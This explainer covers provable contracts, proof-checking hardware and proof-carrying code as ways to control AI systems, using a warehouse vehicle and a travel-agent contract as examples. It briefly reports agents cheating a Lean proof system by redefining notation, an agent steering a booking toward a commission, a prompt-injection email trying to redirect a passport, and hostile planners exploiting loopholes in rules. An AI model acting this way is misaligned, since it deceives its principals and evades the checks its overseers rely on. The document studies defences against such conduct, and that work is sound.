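# Provable contracts and proof-checking hardware for enforcing AI safety

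## What provable contracts and proof-checking hardware are

A provable contract is a piece of secure hardware that checks, on the spot, whether a machine's proposed action obeys rules fixed in advance, and allows the action only if it does. Usually the hardware does this by checking a mathematical proof that comes with the command. The term comes from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), a proposal for keeping control of AI systems that may one day outperform the people who run them. Nobody has built a complete system of the kind they describe, though several of its parts exist separately.

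Suppose an AI system plans the route of a driverless vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse, and keeps sending it new speeds. In an ordinary vehicle, the motor controller, the circuit that feeds current to the motor, follows any speed command it receives. In a proof-gated vehicle, each command must come with a proof that, at the new speed, the vehicle can still stop before it hits anything. A small program beside the motor controller checks the proof and lets the command through only if the proof is valid. The program applies the same check whether the planner works well, has bugs or is under an intruder's control.

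### Specifications, proofs and checkers

"Can still stop in time" is ordinary English, and a program cannot reason about it until someone turns it into a formal specification, a rule in a mathematical language precise enough for that purpose. Suppose (the figures are only illustrative) that the sensors guarantee at least 4 metres of clear floor, that the brakes take at most 0.2 seconds to bite, and that with any permitted load they then slow the vehicle by at least 2 metres per second every second. Suppose too that whatever stands at the end of the clear floor stays put. At speed *v* the vehicle covers *v·t* metres during the delay *t*, and *v*²/(2*a*) metres while it brakes with deceleration *a*. The rule is that for every *t* up to 0.2, every *a* from 2 upwards and every clear distance *d* from 4 upwards,

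*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

A proof is a chain of steps in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. For a command of 3 metres per second, the proof is short. The delay is at most 0.2 seconds, so the vehicle travels at most 0.6 metres before braking starts. The deceleration is at least 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes at most 2.25 metres. The total is at most 2.85 metres, which is less than 4. This proof covers infinitely many cases, because it holds for every load and every state of the brakes that the rule allows. At 4 metres per second, the worst-case total is 4.8 metres, so the statement is false and has no valid proof in a sound logic.

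A rule this simple hardly needs a proof, since the controller could do the calculation itself. Proofs become useful when the rule covers things a small circuit couldn't work out in time, such as other vehicles crossing the aisle, a shifting load, or a blind corner. The builder can then have a large computer elsewhere search for a proof, and put only a proof checker on the vehicle. A proof checker is a small program that confirms that each step of a supplied proof follows the rules of a fixed logic.

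That division of labour relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. The checker can also be small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, and Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, cites another of 708 lines. Either is short enough for one careful person to read in full. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to shrink the search by splitting it, although the program still has to guess a good place to split. If a proof of length 2*n* breaks into two halves that can be searched for separately, the number of candidates falls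 from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is a drop from about a trillion to about two million.

The largest demonstration so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the result a day later. *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that the search took about six weeks and that no human has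 read the whole proof. One independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

The six weeks include a mathematician's choices of direction, so the two times are not strictly comparable, but the gap is real. Twenty-eight minutes would still be too long a delay for controlling a motor, so a proof-gated vehicle needs short proofs as well as a quick checker.

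An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof. If it makes a mistake or cheats, the checker rejects the proof. If it fails to find a proof for a safe command, the vehicle loses time. A weak prover makes the machine less useful, but any risk of harm must come from other sources.

It can come from the statement itself. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean accepted the proof, but mathematicians kept arguing over whether it answers the question originally posed, as the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante notes in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Xataka reprints the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's four questions for any proof described as verified in Lean: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does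 it exploit a flaw in Lean? All but the second apply directly to the warehouse. For example, a proof that the vehicle stops within 4 metres doesn't keep people safe if the clear floor is only 3 metres long.

Buzzard's last question is about the checker. Lean has had bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the usual defence is to run several versions of the checker, written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint reports that two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof also came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

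A trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. On the vehicle, it includes the proof checker, the processor that runs it, and the program that works out the obligation, which is the exact statement to prove before a particular command may run. It also includes the sensor that supplied the figure of 4 metres, the assumed strength of the brakes, and the wire from the checker to the motor. The scheme is attractive because it leaves out the AI planner, which nobody understands, so nobody has to trust it. But even when there are few trusted parts, the guarantee can fail if any one of them is wrong. For example, a wet floor can make the brake figure wrong even if the software is unchanged.

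### The proposal of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches and then exceeds human ability in every area. They think training such systems to behave well is not enough, because someone with bad intentions can always run a copy, and they want designs that stay safe even when the AI is an adversary. They reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so they put the checks where computation turns into action. Their proposal relies on five terms.

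| Term | Definition | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | A system that provably meets formal specifications; it may consist of hardware, software, social arrangements or a mixture | The vehicle together with its software and the site's rules for changing it |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets formal specifications | A motor controller that cannot pass on an unproved speed command |
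| Proof-carrying code | Software that on demand outputs a proof that it meets formal specifications | A braking program that comes with a proof that it always brakes in time |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that controls an action by checking compliance with a formal specification | The checker and the switch between planner and motor |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and update other provable contracts | A device that admits a new speed rule only after an agreed vote |

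The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, the oldest of these ideas, in the 1990s. The other terms have less fixed meanings than the table suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro also define provably compliant hardware more narrowly, as hardware that a provable contract governs. In their account, a provable contract may check a cryptographic signature instead of a proof about behaviour, and a signature shows only that somebody approved the action. Omohundro later allows the checking software to run on a blockchain (a shared ledger maintained by many computers) as well as on secure hardware, and describes the contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and the devices it acts on.

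The proposal uses proof in two ways. A device can check a program once, before it first runs, and remember the result, so that checking adds almost no overhead afterwards. Or it can check every action as it comes, as the warehouse vehicle does. Checking only once requires a program that someone can prove things about, and Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that neural networks will qualify, because their inner workings look too messy. Checking each action doesn't require proving anything about the planner, but every command needs a new proof.

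Their path to safety leans mostly on proofs about programs. It has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof of compliance, under specifications whose strictness matches the risk.

Under the proposal, humans write the specifications with help from AI. AI may also write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. Early work would cover nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

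The second step is the most speculative. A neural network learns a skill, and another program then analyzes the network and rewrites the skill as ordinary code. Tegmark describes how his group trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted Python code from it, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. He calls this a toy example, and addition is far simpler than what a large language model does. The order of the steps is also a problem, because discovering new algorithms means training and running networks that nobody has proved anything about, on the same powerful chips that the standard would reserve for proved code. Either some chips stay exempt, or someone must prove that nothing leaves a training run without passing the check.

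Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate a world of such devices with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a dangerous biological agent. The group must get past every check on its route, so a single check that holds is enough to stop it. The design software releases only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Data-centre chips run only AI programs certified as safe, and chip factories sell only chips with those checks built in. Synthesis machines and drones will not operate without a proof either, and the group's bots cannot post its message without proof that they are human.

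How much protection this layering adds depends on whether the gates fail independently. If they do, and each of three gates lets through one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If all three run the same checker, a single flaw in it can let an attack past all of them. The rules also vary widely in difficulty. "Run only programs with a valid certificate" takes one line to state, but a formula that separates harmless biological designs from dangerous ones is much harder to write. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier targets, such as a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They concede that some components of their plan do not exist yet but maintain that it is the only sure path to controllable AGI.

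The plan fits a family of approaches defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Omohundro wrote with a larger group. These approaches have three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings behave; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the vehicle example, the world model is the set of assumptions about floor, brakes and delay, the specification is the stopping rule, and the verifier is the proof checker. The world model need not be complete, but it should err on the side of caution about anything that affects safety. Writing such models by hand is slow, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn them from experience in a form that can be formally analysed, though it presents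 this as a research vision more than a finished method. An operator in a hurry can ignore a verifier's refusal, so the plan relies on hardware to enforce it.

### What exists in late 2026

Proof checkers are the most mature part. Automated provers have improved the most since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that proved 82.6% of Metamath theorems and could only hope that later systems would prove the rest. Proofs about software lag behind proofs in mathematics. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so only critical areas such as cryptography justified the expense. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI now want AI to do that work in hours or days. He adds that software is much messier than mathematics, that somebody must first write down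 how the program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, proves that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) takes about 17 seconds. Running the model and producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computation per chip as ordinary use of the same model. That might suit an auditor who samples a few replies, but hardly a provider who has to prove them all. The proof also establishes only which model replied, so a dangerous reply from the right model still passes.

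The closest design for controlling actions is the software in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which checks a proof before allowing any purchase, message or other operation that an AI agent requests. Ordinary phones and watches already contain chips with protected areas for secret keys. Nobody has put together the whole chain, from an agreed rule to a tamper-protected checker that controls the only route to a motor, and no industry standard would oblige a manufacturer to fit such a checker.

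To build the warehouse vehicle, a builder would first write the contract by stating the stopping rule and deriving from it the obligation for each command. She would then test whether the rule matches the actual floor, brakes and people. Smart contracts, the programs that move money on blockchains without human approval, have shown what happens when code enforces an agreement and the code is wrong. Next she would build the checker and the processor to run it, then connect them to the motor and decide what the vehicle does while it waits for a proof or after a rejection. Industrial safety controllers already solve a version of that problem, and the locks on nuclear weapons are a precedent for a device that must stay inert until it receives the right authorisation.

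By this point the vehicle works, as long as nobody attacks it. The builder must still protect the checker from a person with tools and time, and find reasons to trust the factory that made its chip. If customers or inspectors are far away, the vehicle has to prove to them that it runs the right checker. Extending the scheme to the AI planner's own computer requires AI chips that run only approved workloads. Somebody has to hold the keys that allow changes to the rules, and the warehouse, its insurer and the government may each want them. Older vehicles without checkers will also be on the same floor, along with people who can drive a forklift by hand.

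## Writing the contract and deriving what must be proved

The builder of the warehouse vehicle starts from the rule that the vehicle must always be able to stop before it hits anything. The checker needs a narrower statement of what must be proved for one particular speed command. A trusted program has to derive that statement from the rule, because a faulty or hostile AI planner could choose one that is easy to prove but has nothing to do with safety. George Necula's proof-carrying code does this for ordinary programs, and the fullest current design for AI agents adapts his method.

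### Necula's proof-carrying code

Necula wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's code inside its kernel, the core program with access to the whole machine. Watching the code while it runs costs time. A cryptographic signature shows who supplied it, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), points out that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. His alternative has four steps:

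1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that the code may perform and the conditions on each. It also states what the code may assume when it starts (the precondition) and what it must guarantee when it finishes (the postcondition).
2. The supplier runs a program that turns the code into a single logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula has a proof, the code obeys the policy.
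3. The supplier finds a proof and ships it with the code.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula.

The second step is mechanical: the generator works backwards through the instructions. At the final return instruction, the formula is the postcondition. An instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the policy allows reading that address. A branch adds two conditions, one for each path. Because a loop can run any number of times, the supplier has to label each one with an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, and the formula then includes the claim that one more pass preserves it.

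Suppose a program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from zero. The policy allows reads only inside the packet, and under the precondition, every packet has at least 64 bytes. The verification condition is that 13 < *n* for every length *n* ≥ 64, which takes one line to prove. If someone alters the code to read bytes 200 and 201, the recipient computes a different condition, that 201 < *n* for every *n* ≥ 64. This is false, and the old proof doesn't match it. If an intruder changes both the code and the proof so that they match again, the new code also obeys the policy.

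Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming packets an application receives. Their policy required each filter to read only the packet and a scratch area, write only to the scratch area, branch only forwards, and leave certain processor registers alone. Allowing only forward branches rules out loops, so every filter must finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. The simplest accepted all Internet packets, and the hardest accepted only those for one destination port, which it had to locate using a byte in the packet.

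Necula and Lee describe their theorem prover as a toy (section *Application*). It took about 5 to 10 seconds per proof when it worked unaided, and when it got stuck the programmer had to supply another fact of arithmetic. The code, proof and linking data together took up 400 to 1,200 bytes, and the proof was about three times as large as the code (section *Validating the Safety Proofs*). The checker was about five pages of C. It checked each filter once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds on 1996 hardware. The filters then ran without further checks, and they were faster than those Necula and Lee built with three competing methods.

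The policy covered only memory and termination. Its postcondition placed no condition on the result, so a filter that accepted all the wrong packets would have passed. Necula's method also requires the whole program in advance. An AI agent, a model that acts by calling tools such as a payment service, chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one, so no complete program exists beforehand.

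### One obligation per action

Proof-Carrying Contracts, the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, therefore asks for a proof about each call. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passwords and documents and carries out the tool calls itself. The parties write the contract in a formal language before work starts. It describes a state, which is the set of facts that matter to the deal (money committed, bookings made, the time), and it contains:

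- clauses, which must hold in every state from start to finish;
- a model of each tool, which lists every state that might occur while the tool runs, including half-finished ones and changes that come from outside;
- a view, which is the part of the state that the agent can see;
- a control step, which the Airlock runs by itself between calls;
- usually a goal, whose proof triggers payment.

A tool model may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that can. From these parts the Airlock works out the obligation. Write *C*(*s*) for "state *s* satisfies the clauses" and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) for "the tool, called with input *i* in state *s*, may pass through state *s′*". Then for every active state *s* that matches the agent's view and satisfies *C*, the agent must prove that

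- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*, and
- *C*(*s′*) holds for every *s′* with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*).

The second condition provides most of the protection. Because the agent doesn't know the full state, its proof has to cover every possibility for the part it can't see, as well as everything the tool might do. The first condition requires the model to list at least one outcome for the call. Without it, "every outcome is fine" would be trivially true of a call with no listed outcomes, and the call would run without any protection. The first condition also lets the designer forbid a call in certain situations by leaving those situations out of the model.

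Necula's verification condition is the same kind of formula for a whole program. The enforcing side must itself build the statement to be proved, as in his scheme. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have cheated a system for submitting Lean proofs by redefining its notation, so that a statement could look right but mean something trivial.

### The travel contract

The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Total commitments, including fees, must never exceed 2,000 euros. The passport may go only to the consulate. Every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model and prompt that both sides fix when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's separate 300 euro fee in escrow.

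In an example session, the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the obligation is false and no proof of it can pass the check. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, and offers 900 euros for the first night. Nothing has been spent yet, so the budget part of the obligation is 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. Lean's standard automation proves the whole obligation in one line.

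Later the agent reads an email instructing it to send the passport to a different address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that an agent reads. The Airlock rejects the call because the recipient isn't the consulate. This check doesn't depend on detecting the attack, or on detecting that the agent favoured the Belvedere for the commission.

Once the agent can prove that all three nights are booked and the visa granted, it calls the settlement tool and the Airlock pays out the 300 euros. The family cannot withhold the money at that point, and the agency cannot collect it earlier. Meanwhile the control step keeps reading the state. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the 30-day deadline comes too close, the control step ends the contract and refunds the family without any request from the agent. In other contracts, the control step can also correct the state before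 it breaches a clause.

Writing such a contract is still hard. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. They suggest that AI systems could draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for useless trips that satisfy every clause. Reviewed templates and ready-made modules for payments or bookings would also save the parties from writing each contract from scratch.

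### What the theorems claim

Under the commitment theorem, a contract's clauses hold at every instant from its start to its close, even in the middle of a tool call, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the tool models cover everything that can happen, that the control step itself preserves the clauses, and that the Airlock runs as designed. For the result to hold whichever agent is inside, the agent must also have no way to act except through the Airlock. The clauses constrain the Airlock's records, so further conditions must link those records to actual hotels and money.

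Under the completion theorem, a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because its starting conditions fail, it settles from a state where the goal holds, or the control step terminates it for an agreed reason. A contract may never end, but if it has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will finish the job, or that the bank will complete a transfer once the Airlock has ordered it.

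Ciliberto and colleagues have mechanised the theory in Lean 4, which means that a proof checker has confirmed the formal proofs. They leave practical evaluation to later work, which would have to measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and what resources the system requires. They add that a fair test must count completed tasks as well as breaches, because an Airlock that rejected every call would have no breaches.

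### The obligation for the vehicle

The same derivation works for the warehouse. The vehicle's distance sensor reads 1.6 metres, and the builder assumes that it can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The planner sees only the reading, so its proof must cover every true distance from 1.5 to 1.7 metres. With the same worst-case brakes as before (a delay of 0.2 seconds, then a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared), the obligation for a new speed *v* comes down to

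0.2*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ 1.5.

At 2 metres per second the left side is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the planner can prove the statement and the command runs. At 2.5 metres per second it is about 2.06, so no proof exists. The limit is about 2.08 metres per second. If the builder had forgotten the sensor error and written 1.6 on the right, a command of 2.15 metres per second would pass, and the vehicle might need 1.59 metres to stop with only 1.5 available.

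An accepted command is safe only if the vehicle brakes in time. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle has 0.1 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.05 seconds. The control step must start braking by then unless a new reading shows more room, so it has to run at least 20 times a second.

The clause also has to hold while the vehicle is braking. A tenth of a second after the brake command, the vehicle has moved 0.2 metres and has not yet slowed down, but half of the 0.2-second brake delay is over. A formula that always allowed for the full delay would count this as a breach, even though the vehicle is stopping as planned. The state therefore has to record the time of the brake command.

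Proofs take time to find, and the vehicle keeps moving while the planner looks for one. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, each request names the view it relies on and an allowance, the number of control steps that may pass before the call runs. The proof must show that the call is safe after any number of steps up to that allowance. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second when it takes the reading, and the planner needs 0.3 seconds to produce a proof. By then the guaranteed distance has shrunk to 1.2 metres. A speed of 2 metres per second requires 1.4 metres, so no proof can cover that long a wait. A speed of 1.8 metres per second requires 1.17 metres and would be safe.

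If the planner requests a shorter allowance and misses it, the Airlock doesn't run the command. The proof is still valid, but it no longer covers the current situation. The control step continues in the meantime, and the planner has to start again from a newer reading. Each accepted proof authorises only one call, so the planner can't save it for later.

### A list, a filter or a proof

The builder could enforce the stopping rule without requiring proofs from the planner. The simplest way is to use a fixed list of permitted actions, such as any speed up to 1 metre per second. A vehicle moving at that speed needs 0.45 metres to stop, so the list is safe wherever half a metre of clear floor is guaranteed and the brakes come on in time. Anyone can read the list, and almost any circuit can enforce it. However, it limits the vehicle to 1 metre per second even when 2 would be safe.

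Many current controls on AI agents are of this kind, though their rules can be elaborate. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, which checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments, and FORGE, whose rules can depend on what several agents did earlier. In the travel contract, a cap of 600 euros per night would keep the trip within 2,000 euros, but it would also forbid a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though that totals only 1,900. A fixed rule is the better choice when the useful actions are few and well known, and when blocking some safe ones does little harm.

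A safety filter computes its own answer, here by evaluating 0.2*v* + *v*²/4 for each command and rejecting or reducing any speed that is too high. For this vehicle the filter is the best of the three, because it never waits for a search and works with a planner that can't write proofs. But all the reasoning happens inside the trusted computing base, so a more complicated rule means more code that the builder has to verify or trust without verifying.

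Requiring a proof with each action makes sense when the safety argument is long or different every time, because the prover doesn't have to be trusted. The Airlock also logs each accepted request with its proof, so either party can check the reasoning again later. The builder pays for the proof search, which can be expensive. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI provers often spend a great deal of computation on failed attempts. The paper's system estimates when to give up on an approach and start again, which cut costs by 28.9% on average on a subset of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Proofs about hotel budgets are much easier than these problems, but a proof about a blind corner might not be.

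The builder can also combine general and case-specific proofs. If someone has proved that a speed cap is safe, applying that result gives a proof for any command under the cap. The planner could use these proofs most of the time and search for a special one only when a command would exceed the cap.

Some contracts produce undecidable obligations, which no program can settle correctly in every case. The vehicle's inequality is decidable. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that when a contract's obligations are undecidable, any safe rule that a program can decide for itself, whether a list or a filter, must reject some safe actions. The Airlock can still enforce such a contract because it only checks proofs, but the agent can't be guaranteed an answer every time. The search for a proof may never end, and some safe actions have no proof at all. If every statement had a proof or a disproof, a program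 could decide the obligations by going through all possible proofs in order until it found one or the other.

*Alignment Contracts* (David et al., 2026), which Ciliberto and colleagues discuss as related work, takes the opposite approach. It restricts the contract language so that its rules are always decidable, but contracts then can't cover anything the language can't express, such as the meaning of a permitted message.

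### Other proof-carrying agents

Other recent designs use the word "proof" more loosely. In Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), every action comes with a certificate that contains a standard description of the action, receipts from the software that handled it, records of who approved it, material for replaying it, and data that protects all this from alteration. The certificate would help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it does not include a derivation showing that the action is safe, so an unsafe action approved by mistake would still have a valid certificate.

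*Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to model and verify an agent's workflow and the sequence of steps it takes. It also explains that agents are harder to handle than the programs and theorems people usually check in Lean because nobody can see inside the language model, information moves between steps without being declared, and the outcome depends on the whole history.

The proposal closest to the Airlock is *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), which would have an AI system called Aristotle translate a financial firm's trading rules from English into Lean, for example "do not execute trades exceeding 10% of available daily capital". When a trading agent proposes an order, a gateway turns it into a statement about those rules, and the order goes out only if Lean proves the statement. The trading agent doesn't supply a proof, so in practice this resembles a safety filter written in Lean.

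Rashie claims that the check takes microseconds, based on a figure of 5 microseconds from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules. That figure measures how long a Lean model takes to evaluate an access request, and nobody has shown that a proof about a trade would be as quick. Rashie concedes that the translation is the main weak point. Lean can confirm that the translated rules compile and that a trade obeys them, but if Aristotle turns a 10% limit into 100%, Lean will approve a trade that spends the whole day's capital.

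## Testing whether the contract matches the physical world

A vehicle can hit an obstacle while carrying out a command whose proof is valid. The earlier command of 2 metres per second relied on a sensor reading of 1.6 metres, with an assumed error of at most 0.1 metres. If the sensor has slipped on its mount and the true distance is 1.3 metres, the checker still accepts the same proof. With the weakest brakes the rule allows, the vehicle needs 1.4 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 metres per second.

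The sensor could also be right but the floor wet, so that the brakes slow the vehicle by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The vehicle then needs 0.4 + 2²/(2 × 1.5), or about 1.73 metres, to stop. The true distance is 1.7 metres at most, so it hits the obstacle. The logic is sound in both cases, but the proof takes the distance and braking figures as premises, which a proof checker doesn't test.

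### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

Ciliberto and colleagues name three conditions that connect an accepted proof to safety in the world.

- Coverage: the model of each tool includes every state that the tool can actually pass through, from any starting point the model permits. The wet floor breaks this condition, because the model of braking leaves out decelerations below 2.
- Fidelity: the contract's state is a valid description of the world when the contract starts, and stays valid throughout every operation. The slipped sensor breaks this one. A description can be cautious and still valid, so "at least 1.2 metres" would have been fine.
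- Adequacy: if a state satisfies the clauses and validly describes the world, the world is safe. With *ρ*(*w*, *s*) for "state *s* validly describes world *w*", this is *ρ*(*w*, *s*) ∧ *C*(*s*) ⇒ *Safe*(*w*).

A contract can be inadequate even when every measurement is correct. The stopping rule sets a minimum for braking but no maximum, so a vehicle that brakes hard enough to throw its pallet onto someone still satisfies the contract.

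Fidelity depends on what a record means. A booking record that means "the hotel confirmed this room on Monday" remains true after a cancellation, but one that means "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false, even though the record hasn't changed. Fidelity also depends on the order of operations. In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment module, the software enters each payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account before any acknowledgement comes back. If the software sent the instruction first, the register could understate what the family had committed.

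Different people have to supply the evidence for these conditions. The middle column below follows Ciliberto and colleagues, and the last column applies the same division to the warehouse.

| Condition | Evidence for the trip | Evidence for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The programmer of each tool, and the services that specify which replies they can send | The brake manufacturer, and whoever looks after the floor |
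| Fidelity | The programmer and operator of the software that records replies, and the hotel that must keep the room | The sensor's manufacturer, and the staff who mount and calibrate it |
| Adequacy | A proof for the formula; the family and the agency for whether *Safe* means what they want | A proof for the formula; the warehouse, its workers and its insurer for whether *Safe* leaves anything out |

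As long as the AI can act only through the checker, the builder can replace the planner without testing the brakes again.

### The assurance case

Ciliberto and colleagues organise all this evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument for why a system should have some property. It forms a tree, with the safety claim at the top and the conditions it depends on below. Each condition gets one or more of four labels:

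- Proof: a mathematical argument from stated premises. For the vehicle, this covers the step from distance, delay and deceleration to stopping in time.
- Assigned responsibility: a named party undertakes to keep a condition true, provides evidence for it, and answers for a failure. The warehouse manager might undertake to keep the floor dry.
- Mitigation: tests, monitoring or independent checks make a failure less likely or less harmful. A wheel-slip detector would do this for the brakes.
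- Accepted risk: the parties know about a possible failure or a gap in the protection and go ahead anyway. For example, somebody may step out from behind a rack when the vehicle is too close to stop.

Ciliberto and colleagues insist that a promise to take responsibility for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the condition holds. If a manager accepts responsibility for the floor, an injured worker has someone to hold liable, but the floor can still get wet. The tree also helps when something changes. For example, if the warehouse resurfaces its floor, the builder can use the tree to find every claim that relied on the old one.

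### Objections from physics and biology

A builder can measure brakes on a wet floor in an afternoon, but Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that a comparable test is possible for the threats Tegmark and Omohundro most want to stop. He first objects that proofs need a complete set of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have one that a program could use to predict harm. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

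He also objects that even perfect rules need accurate data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Dickson's main comparison is with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He accepts that verification makes rovers and driverless cars safer, but he expects guarantees only about rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

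The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar argument about DNA synthesis. The speaker, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, and says he likes formal verification. But he argues that a machine that had to prove its DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would have to extend to quantum chemistry. He thinks adding a world model would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly which threats worry them and why.

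These objections are convincing against a proof that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro describe two tasks. One is to produce designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, and the other is to build synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The second doesn't require simulating a human body. One commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a harder task than the one proposed, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe both.

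### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro, replying to Dickson, denies that he and Tegmark claimed formal methods could find and guarantee rules for every safety property. He mainly argues that people should design systems so that they can be verified. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but a programmer can choose to write a program whose behaviour is easy to prove things about.

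The same can work in physics without a simulation. A weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has constant total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², and a few lines of algebra show that it can never be farther than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. But this proof works because somebody found a quantity that doesn't change, and nobody knows of a similar one for a virus in a human body.

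He also points to bridges, which engineers build successfully from tested rules and tables. A proof checker could confirm that a design follows those rules. But engineers wrote them for colleagues who want the bridge to stand, and someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly warn that an agent optimising within its clauses will exploit the places where they differ from what people wanted. In the warehouse, a hostile planner can deliberately head for the wet patch at the highest permitted speed, rather than reaching it by chance as a careless one would.

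On biology, Omohundro replies that we should start with properties that are easy to state. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a committee or a government database. The proof would then cover the machine's signature check, and people would still judge which sequences are dangerous. This avoids having to define harm. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of such an ambiguous concept is necessarily incomplete. The machine would still make something dangerous if the committee signed its sequence by mistake.

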